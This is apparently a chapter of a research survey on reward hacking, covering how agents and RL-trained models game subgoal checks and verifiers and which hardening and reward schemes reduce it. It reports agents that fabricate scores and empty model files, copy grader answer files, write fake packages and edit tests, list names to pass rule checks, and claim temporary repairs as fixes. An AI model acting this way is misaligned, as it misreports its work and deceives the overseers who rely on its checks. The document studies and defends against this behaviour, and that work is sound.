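An executor can pass a program's check without doing the work because the program tests a consequence of the subgoal, and other actions can produce the same consequence. For example, a program can always correctly determine whether report.csv exists, regardless of the executor's effort or what it wrote in the log, but the executor can pass this test without exporting anything.

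### One consequence, many causes

If a check never rejects honest work, it accepts every state in which the subgoal holds. It usually also accepts some states in which the subgoal does not hold. These are false passes, and the check accepts them even when it evaluates its condition perfectly.

Adding requirements to the check on report.csv makes P smaller, but an agent can still pass a check for 412 rows, each with a date, a customer and an amount, by inventing 412 invoices.

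The fakes that remain often take fewer tokens than doing the work. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents many hours, attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. None of those attempts earned a reward, but *SWE-Marathon* also cites an audit that found exploitable checkers in over 15% of tasks across five other benchmarks.

Agents can also pass unit tests without doing the work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build on their own earlier code, has a task to write an interpreter for the programming language Lua. Lua's "assert" command should stop a program when a condition is false. If every test program is supposed to run to the end, an interpreter whose "assert" does nothing passes them all. The benchmark therefore includes programs that must stop with an error.

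A test of the final state also can't show how the agent reached it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out this limitation in the test-based rewards used to train coding agents.

### A model file that nobody opens

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, ICML 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step work with a command line and a Python interpreter. The four families of tasks are building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, which an agent does either separately or in a chain where later steps need the files from earlier ones.

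The grader runs outside the agent's sandbox and recomputes the expected outputs, using hidden data for some steps. In one log task, the agent finds an abnormal time window, extracts request IDs, and then matches the IDs to stored records. The grader checks that the IDs fall inside the window and that each is matched to the correct record. It also recomputes hashes of the earlier files, so it rejects a forged file even if the format is right. A second program replays the recorded commands and file accesses to label exploits.

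One task was a five-step machine-learning pipeline: preprocess the data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. A submission checker tested whether report.json contained three scores as decimal numbers and whether model.pkl, the trained model, existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code and found that the checker never loaded the model. It then made up plausible scores and created an empty model.pkl. The submission passed every automated check, and only the hidden recomputation exposed the fabrication.

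In an honest run, training produces the model file and evaluation produces the score file, so the files are good evidence of those steps unless an agent creates them some other way.

Thaman uses the term "sequence manipulation" for getting credit for later steps without doing the earlier work they depend on. An agent might forge a completion marker, invent an intermediate file, skip a required check or write the final report without its inputs. This was the most common exploit in chained tasks and made up 31% of exploits overall. It is the closest thing Thaman measured to gaming a subgoal check.

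The benchmark's exploit rate is closer to a measure of how often agents try to exploit a check than of how often they falsely pass it. In one log task, o3 found an index file meant for the grader and copied the request IDs from it, using two tool calls instead of about eight. The IDs were correct, so the run counted as both a success and an exploit. Forged files also count as exploits when the grader rejects them.

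### How often the models did it

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
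| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 both succeeded on about 88% of tasks, but o3's exploit rate was 11.8% and Opus's was zero, so lack of skill doesn't explain why exploit rates differ.

The smallest rates are less exact than they look. Ten instances of six steps, plus the chains, give each model fewer than 100 observations per task family, so a single exploit would produce a rate above 1%. But the published rate for DeepSeek-V3 on the data pipeline is 0.4%. This matters little for comparing the top and bottom of the table, because the 95% confidence interval for R1-Zero runs from 10.0% to 18.5% and V3's ends at 2.6%.

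DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining data, so they are the best pair for testing whether reinforcement learning encourages exploits. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 12 to 15 points higher in all four families. But V3's later training relied mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The gap could come from rewards that reinforced exploits, from the lack of supervised examples, or from R1-Zero's longer reasoning, which gives it more opportunity to find shortcuts. Thaman therefore treats the comparison as evidence about two whole training pipelines.

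The more reasoning-focused models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also had higher exploit rates than related models from the same company. These comparisons are weaker because the models differ in other ways. The Claude 4.5 models had no exploits on standard tasks, though Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their training, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce this behaviour.

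### Longer chains and harder steps

Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The rate rose sharply at five steps, to an average of 8.1%, and then levelled off. According to Thaman, the rate jumped because agents can check their own work in the first four steps, for example by counting rows, but the grader tests the fifth on data or limits they can't see.

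This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because each model ran only five chains of each length. Chains of small routine tasks, which don't follow the same six-step structure, also showed the general trend, at a lower level. Longer chains also offer more opportunities for an exploit. If each step independently had a 1.7% chance of an exploit, about 8% of five-step chains would contain at least one. That would account for the level at five steps, but not for a sudden jump.

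Every model also had a higher exploit rate on the hard variants, which had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks. The median honest success on these variants took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The models weren't being trained during these tests, so the rise reflects what they already did when honest work became harder. Thaman says the opportunities for exploits stayed the same, but the hard variants also had more decoy files. Those files may have added opportunities, since the hardened environment removes decoys as information the agent could misuse.

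In 72% of exploit runs by models that expose their reasoning, the model explicitly justified the shortcut, usually as efficient or practical. The agent in the pipeline example described its fabrication as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time. A monitor that looks for such justifications would miss the other 28% of runs. The longer excerpts in the paper's appendix reconstruct recurring patterns, so their exact wording isn't evidence of what any one model thought.

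### What hardening changed

Thaman then tested four changes to the environment, first one at a time and then together:

| Change | What it does | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | Changes file names, or adds a random code that later files must repeat | 5.2% |
| Step verification | Recomputes intermediate results or requires evidence that a tool ran | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | Removes decoys, stored answers and grading metadata | 4.1% |
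| Hardened boundaries | Protects the checker's files and rejects malformed output | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

Together, the four changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a reduction of 87.7%, while the success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%. If each change had cut the exploit rate by the same fraction with or without the others, 1.3% would have remained, so the changes seem to block mostly different exploits. The starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average for standard tasks in the earlier table, which suggests that this test used a harder mix of tasks.

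Some of the reduction came from removing the opportunity to cheat. Once the index file was gone, o3 solved the log task honestly. The agents may also have used exploits that the labelling rules didn't cover. Thaman read 50 unflagged runs and found none, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%, nearly as high as the original exploit rate.

### Do newer models still do this?

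All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested newer models on 89 command-line tasks. It added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each environment and recorded every access to those files.

Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced the rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%. With an explicit order not to read the folder, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.3% for Gemini. The agents also hacked more on harder tasks.

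These rates are not comparable with Thaman's, because a complete solution in a nearby folder is an unusually easy shortcut. The note in the folder, as reproduced in the paper, describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them. Opening them isn't a false pass in itself. Claude Opus 5, for example, read a test file containing the solution, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without it.

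How often models cheat depends heavily on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where passing requires code that contradicts the specification, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents, the same models cheated on at most 2%.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) traced each value in an agent's answer to the output of a command, an input file or text that the agent typed by hand. Across 108 long professional tasks, all five agent configurations had some passes with no traceable computation behind them, at rates that varied tenfold. This method would catch an executor that typed 412 invoices into report.csv, but it could miss one that used a script to make them up, since those values would look computed. The audit covers final answers,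 so it is an inference that the method would also work on a subgoal's output.

### Right on the examples, wrong on the rule

A unit test usually checks only a few cases of a general requirement. Suppose a subgoal is to write a script that flags overdue invoices, and the check runs it on 20 invoices with known answers. A script that hard-codes the overdue invoice numbers passes, but it can't tell whether any other invoice is overdue.

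Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, measured this on logic puzzles. The model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A weak checker tests only whether the rule labels those trains correctly, so the model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

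The researchers tested for such lists by renaming the trains and cars, keeping all their properties, and checking the same answer again. A general rule still works after the names change, but a list of the old names fails.

On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 Mini at high reasoning effort found a general rule for 44% and passed another 59 puzzles with a shortcut, so about 35% of its passes under the weak checker were false. GPT-5 Nano solved only 3% and took a shortcut on 184 puzzles, so about 96% of its passes were false. The full GPT-5 model took a shortcut only once. Across all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 Mini's shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

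Helff and colleagues found shortcuts only in models trained with automatically checked rewards, though they presumed that the closed models were trained this way. Two Olmo 3 models with such training took no shortcuts, so the training doesn't always lead to them.

Their training experiment is better evidence than the comparison of V3 with R1-Zero because it changed only the checker. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with rewards from the weak checker and the other with rewards from the checker with renamed objects. Under the weak checker, the training reward and the score on renamed puzzles stayed close until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. However, there was only one run with each checker,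 and the model wrote single answers instead of carrying out a plan.

### A package the agent cannot get

Preparing the software environment is often the first subgoal of a coding task, and a developer may treat passing tests as proof that the environment is ready. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) uses repositories built to need a package the agent can't obtain, for example because it is on a company's private server. No honest setup can make the tests pass, so if they do, the agent has written a fake package or changed the tests.

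In early runs with two existing setup systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, agents created a replacement almost every time, and both systems usually recorded success. Repo2Run checks only that the testing tool can import and list the tests, so a fake package with the right names passes. SetupX also uses language-model verifiers that can run the tests, but these also accepted fakes. In another SetupX run, a test needed a secret key. The agent invented one, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected answer in the test to match.

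Matter then tried an explicit rule against writing replacements. With the rule in SetupX's prompt, agents fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without it. With the rule in the repository's documentation, they did so in 21 of 24, partly because many never opened the file. Some agents broke the rule even after mentioning it. One noted that it was not allowed to write a stand-in, then called the fake package "expected environment setup" and created it in the same step.

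Developers write stand-ins for packages when they test code, so some agents that had no rule against this may have been following ordinary practice. That doesn't excuse the agents that had just restated the rule.

A simpler agent, built for the study, allowed a cleaner comparison of remedies. These are the numbers of runs, out of 16, in which the tests passed even though an honest setup was impossible:

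| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that also forbids replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| That policy and the tool | 2 | 0 |
| A prompt that forbids replacements and says to stop | 3 | 0 |
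| That prompt and the tool, with a report ending the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only remedy. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, such a tool greatly reduced undisclosed failures when file reading was broken. The results may differ because Matter's agents could make the tests pass with a fake package, so they had less need to report a failure. With the strict prompt alone, Qwen's other 13 runs continued until they reached the step limit, which suggests that Qwen also needed a clear way to stop.

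The effect of the last remedy also depended on the surrounding system. When Matter added it to SetupX, false passes fell from 15 of 16 runs to 7 with reporting as a text command, and to 0 when every action, including reporting, was a built-in tool call. In Repo2Run, 13 runs still passed falsely with built-in tools. That number fell to 0 only after Matter replaced the prompt, which strongly emphasised passing tests, and removed a reminder after every step to pass them. A subgoal system that keeps telling its executor to satisfy the current check could create similar pressure.

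The agents set up a solvable control repository in every graded run, so the remedies didn't simply make them give up. But the comparisons cover only two impossible packages, and the tests in Repo2Run and SetupX used only Qwen.

### A repair that lasts until the restart

A state predicate's result also depends on when the program evaluates it. The check passes if the predicate is true at that moment, but a subgoal such as "restore the service" requires it to stay true.

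*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 tasks. Each task required the agent to repair one or more faults in running business or messaging software. A repair had to pass both parts, called gates, of a hidden checker. The outcome gate measures errors, delays and completed requests under fresh traffic. The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent protected the data and changed only what the task allowed.

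Of 3,000 trials, 2,129 passed the outcome gate, but 990 of those failed the safety gate. If a checker had tested only whether the service was working, 46% of the repairs it passed would have been unsafe or temporary. In 782 failed trials, the agent's change was in place when the agent declared the work finished but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger.

Those 782 trials show how often a check made too early could give a false pass, but not how often agents exploited this. Fu and colleagues count a temporary recovery as an exploit when the agent intentionally substitutes it for a durable fix, and they used language-model judges to identify exploits. On the 2,272 trials that all four judges scored, GPT-6 Astra classified 3.2% as exploits, Gemini 3.8 Flash 1.0%, and the two Claude models none. Agreement between pairs of judges across all their categories ranged from κ = 0.12 to 0.67,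 so these rates are uncertain.

A separate stress test shows how an agent can make this mistake without trying to game anything. An external process restored a database fault about once per second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each time, it had run a successful test in the short interval before the fault returned. The outcome checks rejected all 11 repairs.

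The invoice task could fail in the same way. Suppose a scheduled job replaces report.csv with an old copy every night. An executor that exports all 412 invoices in the afternoon passes even the strict comparison with the database, but if the mail step runs the next morning, the finance team gets the old figures.

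## Which kinds of checker are gamed most?

Gaming rates from different experiments are hard to compare because the tasks and models differ as well as the checkers. A fairer test is to train one model on one task against several checkers and separately measure the true quality of every output. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. Their model gamed the checkers that rewarded including relevant material but did not penalize irrelevant material.

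### A task with a computable true reward

Companies often control access to an agent's tools with a gate, a program that allows or blocks each request according to a list of rules. In this experiment, a request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role, the level of authentication and the number of earlier violations, and the gate applies the first rule that matches. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A program then extracts the features that the explanation cites.

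The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features caused a decision. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. Suppose the first rule blocks every unauthenticated request to a public website. For such a request, "no authentication" and "public website" together form a minimal sufficient reason, and the user's role is irrelevant unless another rule would also block the request because of it.

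Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall, R, is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, taking whichever reason it covers best. The true reward is

r* = 2PR / (P + R),

minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. If an explanation cites all three features that matter and five that don't, R is 1, P is 3/8 and r* is about 0.55.

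Moya and colleagues proved that a training record lacks outside information about correctness, which the exact score supplies. The score covers the reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself, so it is somewhat closer to a check on an intermediate step than a test of a final answer is. But the model writes one short text and takes no actions, so applying the results to subgoals is an inference.

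### Selection error and optimism

Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested each checker on prepared explanations that cited exactly the right features, half of them, or everything.

Selection error is the probability that a checker gives the higher score to whichever of two explanations has the lower true reward. Tied scores count as half. A checker that always ranks explanations correctly has a selection error of 0, and one that can't distinguish them has 0.5. Rankings matter because GRPO and similar methods compare attempts within a group.

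The signed gap is the average of r̃ − r*, the checker's score minus the true reward. (This is the proxy gap defined earlier, with the sign reversed.) A checker is optimistic if its signed gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Optimism alone needn't do harm. If a checker added 0.2 to every true reward, its selection error would be 0 and the advantages in each group would stay the same.

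### Seven kinds of checker

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to write these explanations. On 96 requests to gates that it had not trained on, its true reward was 0.731. They then trained it for 150 steps against each checker, with eight attempts per step, and recorded both the reward and the exact score. Two control runs used the exact score as the reward. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

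| Checker | What it rewards | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with no signal | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (control) | Relevant features, with a cost for irrelevant ones | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Citing features that guarantee the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Covering a minimal sufficient reason | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
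| Outcome-only | Stating the right decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Random noise, 5% | The exact score, after randomly changing whether 5% of features count as cited | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% | The same, for 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random noise, 30% | The same, for 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | The exact score, but treating some similar features as one | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
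| Outdated | The exact score for a gate with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | The exact formula, applied to citations that a language model extracts | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency checker is the clearest case of gaming. At the end of one run, it gave the held-out explanations an average score of 0.940, although their true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features, and the average number cited rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Citing every feature always passes the check because no feature is left that could change the decision. One explanation from the last step cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision, and it scored 1.00 on the checker but 0.55 on the exact measure. The explanations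 also shrank from about 65 words to 57, so a monitor that flagged long answers would have missed the padding.

The recall-only checker uses a different formula but led to the same behaviour. Its final score on the held-out requests was 0.974, compared with a true reward of 0.692, and citations rose from 6.1 to 7.4.

The outcome-only checker had the highest selection error, yet the model didn't game it. The prompt already contained the decision, so every attempt stated it correctly and received the same reward. All eight advantages were therefore zero in 137 of the 150 steps, and the model learned nothing from those steps. The model's true reward ended at 0.714, within measurement error of its starting value. This result depends on the prompt supplying the decision. The weak checker that Helff and colleagues used also tested only the final labels, but the models did game it, because getting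 the right labels honestly was hard and a list of names was an easy substitute.

Random noise did about as much damage as the sufficiency checker. With ten features, 15% noise changes at least one of them in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰). These runs differ from gaming in their reward and behaviour. With 30% noise, the checker's own score finished at only 0.456, and the model didn't start citing more features. A developer looking at that reward would know that something was wrong, whereas the sufficiency run looked like a near-perfect success.

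A checker can score explanations too low and still do little harm. By the end, the outdated checker was scoring them more than 0.3 below their true value, but it still ranked most of them correctly, and the model finished about as well as the controls. The coarse checker also did little harm, although one of its two runs fell just outside the range set in advance as harmless.

### Why the language-model judge did no harm here

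The run with the judge ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the controls. But this judge, a Claude Haiku model, had an easier task than most because it only had to identify which features an explanation cited. The exact formula then calculated the score, including the deduction for irrelevant features. The weak judge that the policy exploited in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment had to interpret rubric criteria itself. There was also only one run with the Haiku judge.

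Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to game this judge, because the judge initially gave the model's own explanations 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. But it scored the prepared explanations slightly too low. The sign of the gap between the judge's score and the true reward evidently depends on which texts researchers use to measure it, so developers should be wary of relying on the sign alone. The judge's low selection error probably better explains why it did no harm.

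### The direction replicated but the size did not

To combine the two measures, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to the original runs:

damage ≈ β × s × u.

Damage is the controls' average true reward minus the run's, s is the selection error, and u is the share of steps that produced a learning signal. The fitted β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which suggests optimism makes ranking errors more than twice as harmful.

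The raw results of those runs support this only in part. The sufficiency checker and the 15% noise checker had similar selection errors and did similar damage, about 0.20 to 0.23 and 0.19 to 0.22 respectively. The sufficiency checker's β is higher because its optimism did this damage with fewer updates. It gave a signal in only 55% to 66% of steps, while the noisy checker gave one in every step.

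A second set of runs provides stronger evidence. The researchers rewrote the training program in another software framework and tried eight more setups, including a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. The damage from the sufficiency checker was positive in all ten new comparisons, and more than two standard errors above zero in seven. In the setup that most closely matched the original, the damage was 0.083 and 0.093, compared with 0.018 and 0.012 for 15% noise. The recall-only checker did the most damage of any checker in these runs, at 0.122.

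The loss of quality was much smaller than before, though. With the sufficiency checker, it averaged 0.218 in the original runs but was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. The formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for the first replication, but the researchers measured 0.084. They tested whether the size of the trained component or the numerical precision of the weights explained the difference, and neither did. The new β values were 0.57 and 0.18, and the uncertainty range for their ratio runs from 1 to more than 10. The experiment therefore supports a ranking of checkers, but developers can't use it to predict how much a given flaw will reduce quality.

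The model's starting ability had some effect. The weaker Phi model lost only 0.017 under the sufficiency checker, but it lost 0.087 when it was fine-tuned for longer and nothing else changed. The outcome-only checker also looks riskier in the second set. The loss under it was only 0.019 in one run but 0.094 in another, where the reward stayed at the maximum, so a model that receives almost no signal can still drift.

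### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect checkers in reinforcement learning. It concludes that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if the probability also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

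Let ρ⁺ be the checker's false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a right answer. With random errors, a right answer passes with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one with probability ρ⁺, so the advantage of being right is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If a checker randomly accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, J, the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, is 0.7. Training may be slower, but right answers still get more reward on average, and the policy can't change that by altering its wording. If the errors are systematic, a wrong answer with the feature that triggers them can pass every time. It then gets as much reward as a correct answer, and the policy can learn to produce it.

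Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a perfect checker into which they inserted one flaw at a time. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Flaw in the checker | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
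| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The contrast between 85.6% and 0.6% is the most dramatic in Gupta and Joshi's review, but it compares two separately trained models, so no single run fell that far. The model answered about 20% of questions correctly before training, and training against the "python" checker reduced that to 0.6%. The same checker reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 2.0%, compared with 93.5% under the perfect checker, and a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy also collapsed.

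The two trigger words had such different effects because the model could write "Certainly" and still do the calculation, but to use "python" it learned to write something that looked like a program and make up the output. The rewarded behaviour therefore replaced the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference as "conditional advantage", the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger. They then trained models with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. "Reason step by" was common before training and associated with wrong answers, and rewarding it left the model with a true reward of 0.02. "To the result" was also common but associated with right answers, and the model's true reward levelled off at 0.68. "Let me verify" was associated with wrong answers too, but it was rarer, and the model trained with it as the trigger reached 0.89, about the same as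 training without the flaw.

Whether a model exploits a flaw therefore depends partly on how often its policy already produces the trigger, which also enters the calculation of exposure, and on how often the checker accepts it. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect on it. When the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the flaw, probably because their honest answers had begun to pass more than half the time.

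A checker with a lower error rate at the start does not always produce better models. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the checker that accepted nearly correct answers, so that it accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. The checker then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it were worse, probably because the reward pushed them consistently in one direction.

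### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training on short programming problems can tolerate a good deal of random error. With some probability p, they reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts. A reversal turns each advantage A into −A, so the average becomes

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

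At p = 0.2, the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. The trained model scored within 1 percentage point of the clean baseline at rates up to 20%, and about 2 points below it at 30%. These estimates are imprecise, so the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

Reversing whole groups is a mild kind of noise, because it either preserves the ranking within a group or exactly inverts it. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of individual attempts at a rate of only 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Tolerance for noise also varies between models. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of the questions had reversed rewards, compared with 76% without reversals, but a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed. The training method matters too. In an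 earlier version of Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, which did not limit the size of each update, the run with 15% noise collapsed to 0.083, although one control run with the exact reward also did badly.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the score on real tests fell. Each judge was used in only one run, but the pattern looks more like systematic error than random noise.

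Some systematic errors don't cause such damage because the policy can't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhang in which incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but didn't affect accuracy on other problems. The amount of wrongly rewarded code didn't grow either.

### What this predicts for subgoal checks

Many subgoal checks reward an agent for including something. They check whether the log shows a test, whether the report mentions a comparison, or whether a file exists, like the file checks that Thaman's agents fooled. The sufficiency and recall-only checkers are similar, because adding something to an explanation could never lower its score. If the analogy holds, executors trained on such checks should pad their output with unnecessary material.

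Suppose the subgoal in the invoice task is to verify the export, and three tests matter: comparing the number of rows with the database, comparing the invoice numbers, and checking the dates. A presence check rewards the executor for the share of these tests that appear in the log. An executor that isn't sure which tests count should run every test it can think of, including checks of the file size and the spelling of the column names, because an extra test might raise its reward and can't lower it.

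A check that also penalises irrelevance changes this calculation. Say the executor has run two of the three tests, so that P is 1, R is 2/3 and the exact formula gives 0.8. A further test raises the score to 1 if it is the missing one and lowers it to 0.67 if it is irrelevant. Running it pays only if the chance p that it is relevant satisfies

p + 0.67(1 − p) > 0.8,

which means p must be above 40%. Under the presence check, any chance above zero is enough.

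A check for only whether "a test was run" is weaker still, since any test will pass it. By analogy with the trigger words, the result should depend on what else the executor does when it runs a test. If runs that include a test tend to be the careful ones, the executor should improve for a while and then level off, at which point it always runs some test but has no reason to choose a useful one. If the executor can pass by printing made-up test results, it may do that instead of the work, as happened with invented program output in the "python" runs.

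Penalising excess would not catch an executor that invents exactly the three comparisons the checker requires, because its precision and recall would both be perfect. This problem didn't arise in Arunkumar and colleagues' task, which scored the citing of features itself. A subgoal check also has to establish that the tests ran.

The penalty also has to be large enough to discourage padding. When the researchers tested their models on five real access policies, the padded model had the highest exact score of the six they compared, 0.779, though the differences were within the margin of error. It cited nearly every feature and still had a precision of 0.70, so most features must have been relevant to some reason, and padding lowered its score only a little. But if the penalty is too large, an honest executor may skip a sensible extra test because the checker might not count it as relevant.

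This is all inferred from models of about 4 billion parameters on a narrow writing task. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents. The comparison in *Lean4AgenticRL* comes close, and its result is consistent with this inference, since agents repeated commands more often when training did not penalise repetition. But it didn't compare a presence check with one that also penalises irrelevant work. A developer who has to use a presence check could at least count the tests and log entries per subgoal. In Arunkumar and colleagues' original experiment, the padding was detectable from the number of cited features within the first third of training.

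## How should an executor be rewarded for finishing subgoals?

The way developers reward an executor for passing subgoals can change how much it games the checker, even when the executor and checker are the same. They might add a bonus for every subgoal that passes, or reward subgoals only in runs where the whole task succeeds. Under the second scheme, a false pass earns no reward if the task then fails.

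### The same checks under different payments

Suppose the invoice task has two checked subgoals, exporting the invoices and totalling them by customer. Passing each check earns a reward of 0.3, and sending the finance team a correct summary earns 1. An executor that games both checks, with a header-only file and made-up totals, always passes them but never completes the task. An honest executor passes both checks in half its runs and neither in the rest. It completes the task in 10% of all runs, always after passing both checks.

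If training adds the subgoal and task rewards together, a gamed run gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. An honest run gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4 on average, so training favours gaming. If training rewards the subgoals only after the task succeeds, the gamed run gets nothing and the honest run averages 0.1 × (1 + 0.6) = 0.16.

| Payment rule | Gamed run | Honest run |
|---|---|---|
| Every pass pays, and so does the task | 0.6 | 0.4 |
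| Passes pay only if the task succeeds | 0 | 0.16 |
| Only the task pays | 0 | 0.1 |

The size of the bonus matters too. Let B be the total payment for the subgoals, q the chance that an honest run passes them all, and s the chance that it completes the task. With added payments, gaming earns more when B > qB + s, or

B > s / (1 − q).

In the example, the limit on the combined reward for both subgoals is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so each could safely carry a reward of up to 0.1. If honest runs completed the task only 1% of the time, the combined limit would fall to 0.02. Added rewards are therefore most dangerous on tasks that honest runs rarely complete, which are also the tasks where a developer most wants to use them.

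Withholding subgoal rewards until the task succeeds removes the reward only for gaming that makes the task fail. It doesn't fix the checker, so an executor that skips a required comparison with the database, claims to have made it and sends the right totals anyway would still be rewarded for the comparison.

### Payments that cancel out

Training can also pay for progress and take the payment back later. This method is called potential-based reward shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved its central theorem in 1999. A potential Φ gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how much of the task is done. (Φ here is a score for a state, not the ideal completion check.) When the executor moves from state s to state s′, training adds

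F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is a discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is 0 at the start of the invoice task, 0.3 after one passed check and 0.6 after two. Each passed check then adds 0.3 to the reward, as before. But if Φ returns to 0 when the run ends, the last step subtracts 0.6. The gamed run then totals 0 and the honest run averages 0.1, the same as with the task reward alone.

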